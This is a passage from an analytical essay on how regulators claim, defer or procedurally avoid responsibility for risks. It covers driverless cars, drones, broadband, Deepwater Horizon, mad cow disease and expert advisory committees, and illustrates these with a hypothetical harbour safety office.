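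States had to decide how much to require of companies. California passed a law in 2012 that required its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to issue permits for autonomous vehicles. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees taxi-like services, decides whether companies may carry passengers and charge them. A driverless taxi company therefore needs permission from both agencies.

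On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour across San Francisco. The city's fire chief had complained that driverless cars had got in her crews' way dozens of times. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's outside lawyers later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but had a poor internet connection. They also found that staff had not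 pointed out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information. The CPUC suspended its own permit the same day and later fined Cruise $112,500. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. Having several regulators helped, because one of them told the DMV what it had missed. But all the penalties came after someone was seriously injured, and the body that approved the expansion did not judge whether the cars could drive.

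The DMV had claimed only some of the cars that steer themselves. Engineers grade automation from level 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road, and from level 3 up the system does the driving at least some of the time. California's rules start at level 3 because they define an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's control or monitoring.

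Uber tried to use that definition in December 2016. It put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit and argued that they didn't need one because an employee was monitoring each car. The DMV disagreed and cancelled the registrations of 16 cars within a week. Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor had welcomed the industry. In March 2018 one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian there, and the governor suspended its tests eight days later.

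Tesla made a similar argument with more success. In 2020 it began giving selected customers Full Self-Driving, which could steer through city streets, and told the DMV that the system was level 2 because the owner had to supervise it. The DMV accepted this, so Tesla did not need to get testing permits for those cars or report how often people had to take over. In January 2022 the DMV said it was reconsidering that decision, after it saw videos of dangerous use and federal investigations began. It later pursued Tesla for misleading advertising, which let it act without taking charge of the system's safety on the road.

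The two decisions are hard to reconcile on the wording alone, since both companies relied on a human monitor. One possible distinction is that Uber was developing a car to drive itself, while Tesla was selling a driver's aid. Another is that Uber had only 16 cars, with paid employees in them, while Tesla's system would eventually reach hundreds of thousands of owners, and bringing them all under testing rules would have been a huge job. A level 2 car also has a driver to blame, but NHTSA still pressed Tesla into recalling more than two million cars in December 2023 because the company's simpler system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive.

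### Which theory fits

Each agency claimed one part of a technology and refused another, so the table compares decisions within each technology. The entries for benefit and blame are judgements about what officials could have expected at the time.

| Decision | Visible benefit | Likely blame | Fit with core mission | Rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto tokens in general (SEC, 2017 to 2024) | Court victories and fines | High after FTX | Close | CFTC | Claimed through lawsuits |
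| Meme coins (SEC staff, 2025) | Small | Frequent losses by speculators | Disputed | CFTC, FTC, states | Disclaimed |
| Drone flight (FAA) | Safe skies | Very high for a collision with an airliner | Close | Few | Claimed |
| Drone privacy (FAA) | Small | Low, mostly complaints | Poor | FTC, Commerce Department, states | Refused |
| Hostile drones (Justice, Homeland Security) | Protected events | Very high for an attack | Close | Defense Department, local police | Sought the power |
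| Driverless taxis (California DMV) | New industry, safer roads | High after an injury | Close | CPUC, NHTSA | Licensed, then suspended |
| Driver assistance (California DMV) | Small | Shared with the human driver | Partial | NHTSA | Left outside testing rules |

Niskanen's theory that agencies seek larger budgets fits these cases worst. The FAA declined to write privacy rules for drones, though they would have given it a reason to ask for more staff, and the SEC gave up authority over meme coins when tens of billions of dollars had gone into them. Reputation theory fits cryptocurrency before 2025 better, because the SEC and the CFTC pressed their claims hardest when they had a rival and a recent scandal. The SEC's later retreat fits the theory that agencies follow political direction.

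The drone cases support Wilson's explanation. The FAA fought over a foam aircraft weighing a few pounds but declined to take on a subject that worried far more people, because the aircraft was closer to its usual work. The DMV's treatment of Cruise fits the reputation explanation, since the agency moved fast once it appeared that a company it had licensed had misled it. Its treatment of Tesla is the best evidence for blame avoidance in the table, although the wording of the rules and the number of cars would also explain it.

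Wilson's theory and blame avoidance predict the same decision in most of these cases, because an agency is usually worst at the tasks furthest from its mission and so has most reason to fear blame for them. The exceptions are two of the drone cases, in which the agencies followed their missions. The FAA refused to regulate privacy although it had little blame to fear, and the two departments asked for power over hostile drones although they had a great deal to fear. If the Harbour Safety Office behaved the same way, its director would be less troubled by how bad a fire could be than by its starting in a battery.

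## Deferring to other bodies and relying on procedure

An agency can accept that a danger falls within its mandate and still do little about it. Its officials can say that another body should act first, or they can follow a fixed procedure that doesn't require them to examine the danger closely. Either tactic is harder for outsiders to spot than an open refusal, because the agency stays formally involved.

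### How deferral works

Suppose the director of the Harbour Safety Office wants to avoid regulating the battery barge without claiming that it is outside her mandate. She tells the town council that the electricity regulator is better placed to judge battery safety. She adds that an international engineering body is drafting a standard for floating batteries, and that the Office will consider its own rules after she has read it. In the meantime she can publish voluntary guidance, as several agencies have done for AI. Two years later a councillor asks why nobody has inspected the cooling system, and she replies that it would be premature to act before the standard is ready.

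Everything the director said may be true, but the engineering body never promised a date, and its standard will not get the barge inspected. The electricity regulator may be waiting for the Office to act. The director has admitted that the Office has some role, which she could have avoided by refusing outright. But nobody can accuse her of ignoring the barge, and she can still step in later if doing so becomes popular.

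Officials can also defer without saying so, by assuming somebody else's check will catch what theirs misses. *Neglected Risk Regulation* (Rothstein, 2002) describes how this happened during Britain's mad cow crisis. The government banned certain cattle offal from human food in 1989 and from animal feed in 1990. Meat inspectors enforced the first ban and trading standards officers the second. Agriculture ministry officials were confident the food ban would make up for any weak enforcement of the feed ban. But meat inspectors thought disposing of the offal was a matter for animal health, and trading standards officers didn't normally work in slaughterhouses. The offal regularly contaminated meat meant for feed until the government tightened enforcement in 1995.

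### The FCC hands broadband to the FTC

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcasting networks, gave up most of its oversight of broadband in 2018 and left the work to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2015 the FCC had classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which let it ban internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. That classification also kept the FTC from overseeing broadband providers, because the FTC has no power over "common carriers" such as telephone networks. In December 2017 the FCC voted three to two to reverse the classification and drop the bans, and the change took effect in June 2018.

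The FCC still required providers to publish how they manage traffic, and the FTC could sue a provider that deceived its customers. The FCC's majority argued that the FTC had long experience of protecting consumers and that heavier regulation discouraged investment. But when the FCC voted, a court was still deciding whether the FTC had power over broadband from companies that also ran telephone networks. The FTC won that case in February 2018. If it had lost, the FCC would have left much of the industry to an agency with no authority over it.

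The FTC mostly acts after a company has done something wrong. In 2014 it sued AT&T for slowing connections sold as "unlimited", and AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019. An overcharged customer can wait five years for a refund, but a fire crew needs its connection immediately. In summer 2018 Verizon cut the data speed of a Santa Clara County fire command vehicle to about a two-hundredth of normal while crews fought a huge wildfire. Verizon blamed a customer service mistake. The old bans might not have prevented the slowdown, because it came from a data limit in the department's contract.

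In *Mozilla v. FCC*, decided in October 2019, a federal appeals court upheld the new classification but found that the FCC had failed to consider public safety. Congress had created the agency partly to protect life and property, and Santa Clara County and others had warned of the danger before the vote. The judges noted that a penalty imposed afterwards cannot undo the harm when communications fail in an emergency. They ordered the FCC to reconsider and struck down its attempt to stop states from writing their own rules, because the FCC could not override the states using authority it said it did not have. California began enforcing its own law in 2021.

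The FCC reconsidered in October 2020 and upheld its decision. It said the handover was unlikely to harm public safety, partly because emergency services tend to buy specialised connections. A new majority reclaimed authority over broadband in April 2024, but another appeals court overturned that decision in January 2025. Following *Loper Bright*, the judges interpreted the statute themselves and ruled that broadband falls outside the FCC's telecommunications powers. Campaign groups that supported the rules decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court. The FCC first gave up this authority by choice, but it is now under a legal limit that Congress would probably have to remove.

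Fear of blame explains little of this. The commissioners acted in public, against a campaign that produced millions of comments, and the FCC's position changed with the party of its majority, much as the EPA's did on climate change. The court's finding on public safety is troubling whatever the motive, because officials who decide that another body is responsible for a subject may stop considering the effects of their own withdrawal from it.

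### When another body should go first

Deferral is often sensible. The Office's chemists might judge battery cooling badly, and two sets of conflicting rules could make the barge more dangerous. Deferral is sound if the other body has the power and staff for this job and has agreed to do it, and if somebody watches the barge until that body starts work. The director could check most of this by phoning the electricity regulator. She could also set a date on which the Office will act if nobody else has.

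A reasonable division of labour can still miss a danger, as Rothstein found with radon, a natural radioactive gas that can collect in buildings and cause lung cancer. General inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) left radiation to a few specialists, who concentrated on places that use it, such as hospitals and nuclear sites. But radon builds up in ordinary workplaces. An expert at the government's radiation advisory body suggested that it might kill as many as 250 workers a year, about the same number as die in all workplace accidents. Rules on workplace radon dated from 1985, yet by about 2000 fewer than 10,000 of 110,000 workplaces had been tested.

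Cost and resistance from businesses don't explain the delay. A test cost about £160 and repairs about £1,500, and one council that asked 500 businesses to test had to serve legal notices on only 18. Blame avoidance doesn't explain it either, since hardly anyone outside the field had heard of the problem. An HSE official told Rothstein that there was "not a lot of kudos in pushing radon".

### Replacing judgement with protocol

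Hood calls the procedural tactic protocolization. Officials follow written steps, such as the Office's checklist, instead of using their own judgement, so after an accident they can show that they followed procedure. Hood and Rothstein describe this advantage as a "due diligence" defence, backed by records that an auditor can check. Advice from an expert committee can serve the same purpose.

Officials may also fill in a form in whichever way protects them. After a 1997 law made British police keep a register of child sex offenders, police, probation and welfare services assessed released offenders with checklists and shared the results. Many officials told Hood and Rothstein that the checklists limited blame if somebody reoffended. Local police and probation officers erred on the side of caution and put a large number of offenders in the "high risk" class. This made those offenders harder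 to house, and a label that covers so many people is also less useful for deciding whom to watch.

Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonization*, distinguish societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten regulators through lawsuits, administrative failures or damage to their reputations. They argue that managing institutional risks can come to displace managing societal ones.

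Rothstein explained the process in a London School of Economics magazine (2006). It begins when a government delegates work to independent regulators and then scrutinises them closely to make up for their distance from voters. Regulators have to record their failures and anticipate new ones. They find it useful to describe their work in terms of risk, because estimating probabilities lets them acknowledge in advance that some things will go wrong. They then start to manage the threat to themselves as a separate task. The same habits spread to fields that few people used to think of as risk management, such as probation and child welfare.

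One of Rothstein's examples is local councils that took down hanging flower baskets although the baskets had caused no accidents. Removing them eased the councils' legal worries but left the public without the flowers. It would be worse if the Office's inspectors spent their week perfecting the barge's file instead of testing its cooling system.

Rothstein notes that the idea assumes a tightly supervised system in which officials must account for every gap, and that most real systems are looser. He also accepts that regulators who fear for their reputations may make sounder decisions. Having called a risk small may do little for a regulator if the disaster then happens, he adds, which limits how well paperwork can protect regulators when harms are rare and severe.

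### The reviews before Deepwater Horizon

In April 2009 the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) approved BP's plan to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. American law also required it to assess the environmental effects of its major decisions.

In 2007 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) assessed a five-year leasing programme, then the planned lease sales in the Gulf, and then the particular sale at which BP would obtain the site. In one of these assessments, MMS estimated that a large spill would most likely be 4,600 barrels and predicted that most of the oil would disperse within ten days. When BP submitted its plan for the well itself, MMS did no further assessment. It applied a "categorical exclusion", an exemption dating from the 1980s for types of decision that officials consider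 unlikely to do significant harm. Nobody examined the risks of this particular well, because the early assessments covered too many possible wells to consider each one and the exemption removed the later review.

BP's plan included a worst case, a blowout of 162,000 barrels a day. The company certified that it could respond to such a spill and cited its regional response plan, which MMS had approved. The 2009 edition of the regional plan listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, although none live in the Gulf, and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as an adviser. The plan contained every required item, but it seems unlikely that anyone had tested whether it would work.

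The well blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Government scientists estimated that it released 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, roughly a thousand times the figure in the 2007 assessment. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 2007 figure was a forecast of the most likely large spill, and may have been reasonable as one. But deciding whether anyone could cope with the worst spill required an estimate of how large that spill could be.

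This is good evidence that an agency can complete a procedure and still miss the danger, but it only weakly supports the claim that fear of blame was the reason. Congress had given MMS only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, too few for a full assessment, and the billions of dollars from leases and royalties gave the government a reason to keep approvals moving. *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) cites a presidential commission's finding that MMS officials knew new drilling technologies carried significant environmental risks but had no rules for them.

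Despite the agency's paperwork, the director of MMS left within six weeks of the explosion, and the government later split the agency into separate bodies.

### Six British regimes

Hood and Rothstein studied how six British systems handled demands for openness over about two decades, and found more direct evidence of officials using procedure to limit blame. Openness matters to the theory because it makes failures easier to see and to blame on someone.

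| Risk | Demands for more openness | What the responsible bodies did |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in homes | Few | Published levels by area, not by house |
| Dangerous dogs | Occasional bursts of attention | Kept no general record of attacks |
| Road accidents | Few, from a fairly open start | Continued to publish accident figures |
| Released child sex offenders | Strong, from the public and press | Shared information among themselves, used checklists and resisted public disclosure |
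| Pesticide residues | Strong, from the public and campaigners | Delayed naming food retailers; denied the problem in drinking water, then published results |
| Benzene in air | Strong, from green groups and the oil industry | Published measurements, set distant targets and gave local councils the responsibility |

Hood and Rothstein expected organisations to retreat in stages. An organisation would first rebut its critics, then rearrange its work without changing its values, and change those values only if the pressure continued. Only drinking water clearly followed this path. A 1980 European rule limited pesticides to 0.1 parts per billion, and at first British officials assumed that most supplies met the limit. Research soon showed that many English supplies did not. Ministers replied that most of the breaches were harmless and told water suppliers that they could ignore the limit as long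 as they met looser health standards. After the government privatised water in England and Wales in 1989, the companies had to monitor their water and publish the results, and they spent about £2 billion to meet the limit.

Elsewhere the responses came in no fixed order. Hood and Rothstein compare the pattern to a Catherine wheel, a spinning firework. An organisation tries one response, such as delay or a new checklist, and if the pressure continues it tries another. Some organisations prepared excuses before anyone had criticised them, which the study calls "prebuttal". A few councils abandoned a service by refusing to house high-risk offenders.

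The best support for a blame-prevention reading is that organisations' responses to openness varied with how it would affect them, which a general dislike of openness would not explain. The police, who would face the anger if a registered offender attacked a child, fought disclosure hard. Officials responsible for benzene published their measurements without much resistance. They had much less to fear, because cleaner engines and fuels were likely to meet the target before it took effect in 2004. Food companies wanted openness about how officials set standards but not about who had broken them. Privatised water companies had little reason to object because they could pass the whole cost of compliance on to their customers.

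The regulation of benzene also combined deferral with procedure, so that each level of government would have a defence if the air stayed dirty. In 1995 central government made local councils responsible for assessing air quality, although it kept control of the trunk roads that carried much of the traffic. A council that missed the target could defend itself by producing an action plan.

Hood and Rothstein examined only three high-pressure cases closely, and they call their conclusions tentative. They inferred many of the motives from conduct, and officials who cared only about safety might have done some of the same things. For example, police who share information about an offender spread the blame for a mistake, but they also learn more about him.

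### Neglect without fear of blame

Besides the blind spots that Bach and Wegrich describe, officials can neglect a risk because the way their organisation works makes inspectors less aware of the danger or less convinced that the rules about it matter. Rothstein calls this "institutional attenuation". It is most likely when, as with radon, the danger is unfamiliar, responsibility is scattered and inspectors gain nothing by pursuing it.

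Rothstein's study of chemicals leaking from plastic packaging into food describes both this kind of neglect and deliberate avoidance. From the late 1950s two ministries left the packaging industry to regulate itself. They stayed out of it because they didn't want to seem to endorse a voluntary scheme that might conflict with food safety law, which Rothstein describes as blame avoidance. Legal responsibility fell to local inspectors, who had few reliable tests and worried more about customers swallowing bits of packaging. When government surveys found high levels of chemicals in food, nobody passed the results on to the inspectors for action. The ministries may have been avoiding blame, but most inspectors didn't know there was a problem.

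Baldwin and Black sort the influences on a regulator's priorities into three groups: how its officials think about risk, what its law and resources allow, and what it must do to keep political and public support. Blame belongs to the third group, and officials may consider it when they choose which risks to take responsibility for. The other influences often lead regulators to neglect rare, severe risks too. Inspectors see slips and falls every week and may never see an explosion. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority concentrated on immediate problems such as the mis-selling of financial products and spent little time on the possibility that a large bank would fail.

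British and Irish environmental regulators depend on fees from the sites they license, and operators want visits in return for their money. This arrangement favours checking one site at a time over studying a danger that affects a whole industry.

Some of what Baldwin and Black report goes against the theory of narrow mandates. Regulators often give extra weight to events that could harm many people, even unlikely ones, because the public cares about them. But after the Buncefield fuel depot in England exploded in 2005, the official investigation found that nobody in the planning or regulatory system had considered the danger to people living nearby. According to Baldwin and Black, this was because the danger lay outside the planners' and regulators' mandates. It was overlooked even though the HSE and the Environment Agency inspected the depot jointly. The HSE ranked the depot as a higher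 priority than the Environment Agency did, which caused conflicts between them.

### The case for procedure

A director with complete discretion could approve one company's barge because she trusts its manager and refuse another because she doesn't. Written steps make her treat the two alike and let a refused company see why it was refused. They also help reduce favouritism inside an agency. Baldwin and Black report that when Scotland's environmental regulator began choosing priority problems in 2009, its managers gathered evidence from across the organisation so that the "pet projects of the loudest shouters" would not win. Senior staff then chose partly on other grounds, spreading the projects across departments to avoid seeming to favour anyone.

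Records also let outsiders find mistakes. Anyone can compare the 4,600-barrel spill MMS assumed with the actual spill of 4.9 million barrels, because MMS had to write its assumption down. If an experienced official had approved the well after a private conversation with BP, investigators might never have learned what kind of spill she expected. Even a procedure that officials adopt to protect themselves can produce information that others use. Hood and Rothstein point out that councils had to draw up local responses to air pollution using published measurements, whatever reason central government had for giving them the job.

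Especially with rare dangers, a compulsory step can make a busy inspector check something she would otherwise never get to. What she learns depends on the step. A form might require her only to note whether a barge's batteries have a cooling system, which she could do from the quay, or it might require her to switch the system off and record how hot the batteries get.

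## Arm's-length agencies and expert committees as protection from blame

A minister who doesn't want to decide whether the battery barge may stay can leave the decision to the Harbour Safety Office, an arm's-length body, which means it works at some distance from ministers. The Office's director can then put the question to a panel of battery engineers. The minister and the director each give up some control over the decision in the hope of avoiding some of the blame, but they are sometimes blamed anyway.

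### Why legislators delegate

In *Legislative choice of regulatory forms* (1982), the political scientist Morris Fiorina asked why Congress so often creates an agency to regulate something when it could write a law and let the courts enforce it. One possible answer, he suggested, is that legislators who give an agency a general mandate "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility for the consequences" of its decisions. Suppose the legislature has to decide how far a floating battery must be from the nearest house. A short distance would anger residents, and a long one would anger the electricity company. If the law only requires the Office to "ensure an adequate distance", every member can vote for safety and leave the director to choose the distance.

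In a 1977 book on Congress, Fiorina argued that legislators can benefit a second time by helping constituents who complain about an agency. A legislator who voted for the vague law can write to the agency's director on behalf of whichever side dislikes the number she set.

A legislator who delegates a decision gives up credit as well as blame. If choosing the distance herself would bring her 40 units of credit and 60 of blame, and delegating removes half of each, her net loss falls from 20 units to 10. If the figures were reversed, delegating would halve her net gain, so she would rather decide for herself. Legislators can therefore be expected to delegate the decisions they think will be unpopular. Rare, severe risks are good candidates for delegation because preventing them earns so little credit.

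In return, the agency gets discretion and often money and staff. Hood and Martin Lodge call such understandings "public service bargains". The director chooses the distance herself and accepts that people will blame her if it proves too short.

Fiorina explored these ideas without drawing firm conclusions, and thought most of the possible explanations for delegation were compatible. Legislators who know nothing about batteries have a good reason to let someone who does set the distance.

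### A laboratory test

In practice, people delegate both to use others' expertise and to avoid blame, so *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) used a game in which expertise didn't help. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and the second player and 1 each to the other two. She could also leave the choice to the second player, who then had to decide. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

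In all, 920 people took part in seven versions of the game. The table shows how many points the average punisher took after an unequal split.

| How the unequal split came about | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
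| First player could only be fair or delegate, and the second player chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to another person cut the first player's punishment by about two-thirds. People still gave more punishment to a first player who had delegated than to a second player who had never had a choice. Leaving the decision to a die gave less protection, perhaps because people could not punish the die instead.

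First players seem to have anticipated this. The share who delegated was 17 per cent when punishment was impossible and 56 per cent when it was possible. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the equal split and 4.73 for the unequal one. In a ten-round version, punishers did not learn to see through the tactic, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

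The first players did lose control when they delegated. In the main version, 20 of them delegated, and only 8 of their second players chose the unequal split, which would have paid both players more. In the version without punishment, 5 of 6 did. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that people who receive the blame along with a decision may take more care over it. If the same is true of regulators, a minister who passes responsibility for the barge to the Office could make the town safer, even if she only wants to protect herself.

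Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a way to calculate responsibility. An observer first estimates how likely the unfair result was before anyone moved. Each player's responsibility is the share of the increase from that estimate to 100 per cent that her move caused. In the main version, 39 per cent of groups ended with the unequal split. Once a first player had delegated, the chance was 40 per cent, so her move added one of the 61 points and the second player's choice added the other 60. When first players could only be fair or delegate, delegating raised the chance from 50 to 64 per cent, so they were responsible for 14 of the 50 points, or 28 per cent.

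In the laboratory, these first players received about 35 per cent of the punishment given to the two players, compared with 25 per cent in the main version. The measure assigns too little blame to people who delegate, but it explained punishment better than measures based on dislike of inequality or on the players' intentions.

It also implies that delegating a decision protects a minister only if people believe that the Office might refuse. If everybody knows that the Office approves whatever she sends it, sending it the barge guarantees approval, and she is fully responsible for the result. But an Office that might refuse could also stop a barge that she wants.

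### Potholes in Normaltown

The Zurich students saw who had decided what, but most residents have only a vague idea of who runs a public service. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a place called Normaltown and showed them three photographs of badly damaged streets. They then gave each group of 250 a different account of who managed the repairs and asked how much local politicians were to blame, on a scale from 0 to 100.

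Average blame was 80.6 among people who read that politicians ran the work from day to day, and 75.4 among those who were told nothing about the management. When managers in a separate unit of the local government ran the work, blame averaged 76.4, which was 4.2 points lower than under politicians (margin of error 0.5 to 7.8). When a private company ran it under contract, blame averaged 77.9, which was not reliably different from the average for politicians or for people told nothing.

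None of the explanations reduced blame below the level among people who read no explanation. Delegation reduced blame only in comparison with politicians who had visibly taken charge, which may be rare. James and colleagues looked at the websites of 20 English local governments and found only one that presented politicians as managing street repairs. If voters have never heard of the repair unit, a politician may gain nothing by telling them about it.

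Private contracts may protect politicians better than this suggests. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross‐cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. Contracting out reduced blame, although the effects were typically weaker in the two East Asian settings, so the direction of the result seems more secure than its size. Potholes are also a familiar failure for which many people already blame the council, and residents exposed to smoke from a battery might care much more about who signed the permit.

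### Hospitals in Norway and trains in Denmark

Norway's government took over public hospitals from the counties in 2002 and placed them under regional enterprises with their own boards. Mortensen (2013), in *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects*, analysed more than 1,200 newspaper articles on health care from before and after the change. Articles about problems put less blame on central authorities after the reform, even though the central government now owned the hospitals. The shift was substantial but came with a delay.

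The Danish state railway, DSB, became an independent public company in 1999, partly to free it from political decision-making. Mortensen's *Agencification and Blame Shifting* (2016) used this case to examine whether such a reform changes how readily managers blame politicians and how ministers and members of parliament respond.

The change gave Danish transport ministers no extra protection from blame in newspapers. Between 1995 and 2007, three national papers published about 3,000 articles that held somebody responsible for good or bad news about DSB. They held the minister mainly responsible in 5.5 per cent of these articles before the change and 6.6 per cent after it, a difference small enough to be chance. They held DSB mainly responsible in about 64 per cent both times, so the minister was getting little of the blame even before the change. The papers held the minister mainly responsible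 more often in negative articles (7.1 per cent) than in positive ones (2.5 per cent).

After 1999, articles were somewhat more likely to blame the minister in periods when the rail company DSB had a lot of bad press, so his distance from the company protected him less when he needed it most. An agency may therefore offer a minister little protection from blame after a disaster, but the correlation was weak, and late trains are much less serious than a disaster.

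### When the minister still seems to be in charge

An independent body can publicly dispute a minister's criticism. When DSB lost a contract for trains in Jutland to the private company Arriva, DSB and the transport minister accused each other in the press of unfair conduct.

Britain's home secretary Michael Howard had a similar experience with the Prison Service, which had become a semi-independent agency in 1993. Three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst prison in January 1995. After a critical report that October, Howard dismissed the head of the service, Derek Lewis, and told Parliament that ministers were responsible for policy and Lewis for operations. Lewis said that Howard had constantly interfered in operations, and the government later settled his legal claim. In 1997 a television interviewer asked Howard roughly a dozen times whether he had threatened to overrule Lewis. The distinction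 between policy and operations had let Howard keep his job, but he could not easily answer the question because he had wanted to control the prisons as well as avoid blame for them.

Defining each party's role may not solve the problem either. *Decoding blame and accountability*, which combines a nationally representative survey experiment with a study of online discussion, reports that people tended to blame the higher levels of a joint project as well as the front-line organisation whose work had failed. Even clear definitions did not correct this. Part of the reason was hostility to the international charities involved, so the result may not apply to a minister and a port inspectorate.

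Governments that do keep their distance face other problems. In a review of research on European agency reforms, Dan found better processes and more attention to results and users, but less clear evidence of better accountability. Researchers raised concerns about fragmentation, coordination or stability in 46 per cent of the studies. Ministers may also prefer not to look closely, because a minister who reads a report about weak inspections at the Harbour Safety Office can no longer say that she didn't know. Dutch law requires ministers to evaluate their independent bodies, but they have evaluated only about one in seven as often as required.

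### When the FDA asks for advice

An agency can in turn pass responsibility to outside experts by consulting them. The FDA has expert committees that publicly question the company behind a medicine and the agency's own staff, then vote on whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The votes are not binding, so the committees can influence a decision only by persuading the people who make it. The same is true of the AI institutes that several governments have set up without regulatory power.

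Susan Moffitt, an American political scientist, studied which medicines the FDA took to its committees, first in a 2010 article and then in her book *Making Policy Public* (2014). She found that the FDA tended to seek public advice when a medicine was novel and the evidence uncertain, and when a good outcome depended on people outside the agency, such as doctors who had to prescribe the medicine correctly. Her finding contrasts with many theories of bureaucracy, which assume that officials prefer secrecy. She argued that public advice in these cases serves the agency's reputation and can also improve the result, because a public meeting brings in knowledge that the staff lack and makes doctors aware of the dangers.

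Blame avoidance would explain Moffitt's finding almost as well. Novel medicines with uncertain risks are the most likely to injure patients after approval, so an official afraid of blame would want a committee's vote on record for the same medicines as a conscientious official would.

The FDA sometimes overrides its committees' votes. In an analysis of decisions from 2010 to 2021, Daval and colleagues (2023) found that it approved 97 per cent of the medicines that its committees supported and about a third of those that they opposed. The 97 per cent figure is a little surprising, because the agency has most to fear from approving a harmful medicine. But the FDA chooses which medicines the committees review, and it may send them few that it has already decided to reject.

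An agency that asks for expert advice and then ignores it can attract more blame than if it had never asked. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered aducanumab, a medicine for Alzheimer's disease. When asked whether the one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the medicine worked, ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA approved it the following June. Three committee members resigned in protest, and two congressional committees investigated.

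### When governments appoint inquiries

After a disaster, ministers can ask an independent inquiry to examine who was responsible. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) studies when they did so in British crises. Inquiries can help a government learn and hold people to account, but he found that short-term blame avoidance strongly influenced the decision to appoint one, as did media attention and the government's popularity.

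An inquiry gives a minister a reason not to answer questions until it reports, often years later. James and colleagues cite the same research as finding that inquiries have, in some circumstances, shifted blame from ministers to agencies. Ministers lose control over the report, but they usually choose the chair and write the terms of reference. For example, a Labour government announced the inquiry into mad cow disease in December 1997, seven months after taking office. The terms of reference covered events up to 20 March 1996, so the report dealt only with the decisions of Conservative governments. That date was also a natural place to stop, because ministers announced that day that the disease had probably reached humans.

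### Mad cow disease

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Two years later ministers asked the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to chair a working party on it. He and three colleagues reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

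The inquiry, chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that officials and ministers had kept citing the Southwood report for years as if it were settled science, when it was a provisional opinion that new evidence might overturn. Such evidence appeared in 1990, when vets found a similar disease in a domestic cat, which suggested that BSE could pass to other species. Because ministers repeated the working party's conclusion without the warning, the scientists appeared to have promised that beef was safe.

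In 1990 the government also created the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a standing committee to advise on matters relating to such diseases. Its remit was broad enough for officials to ask the committee what the government should do as well as what the science showed. The Phillips inquiry criticised this because the committee's advice could in practice become the decision. How much risk the public should accept, and at what cost to farmers, is a political question, and specialists in brain disease have no special authority to answer it.

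In March 1996 SEAC concluded that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. It recommended that meat from cattle older than 30 months be deboned under supervision. Ministers accepted the recommendation at once, but shops and consumers didn't trust it, and within about two weeks the government banned meat from those cattle from human food. The human form of BSE has since killed 178 people in Britain.

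The Phillips inquiry found that the government had not lied, sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote, and was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. It did not conclude that ministers had used their scientists to avoid blame. Officials who believe a danger is remote have little reason to prepare a defence against blame for it. The government used the committees mainly to reassure people, which in Hood's terms is closer to a presentational strategy than to an agency one.

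Ministers also went further than their advisers on the most important measure. The working party had proposed keeping certain cattle offal out of baby food only, but the 1989 ban covered all human food. However, the inquiry found that the government had played down the ban's importance to public health, which may help to explain the weak enforcement that Rothstein described.

The committees gave the Conservative government little lasting protection. The public felt betrayed in 1996, and the inquiry criticised ministers and officials by name. It advised departments to keep enough in-house experts to understand and question a committee's advice, which would make it harder for a minister to say she had simply followed the scientists.

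### "Following the science"

Thirty years after the Southwood report, British ministers used scientists in a similar way during the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020 ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science", meaning the advice of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The government at first kept the group's membership secret, so outsiders could not check whether the members agreed or what ministers had asked them.

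The phrase became harder to use once SAGE's papers were public. On 21 September 2020, SAGE listed a short national lockdown among the measures the government should consider at once. Ministers decided against one, and when the papers came out three weeks later, journalists could compare the advice with the decision. England went into a second lockdown on 5 November.

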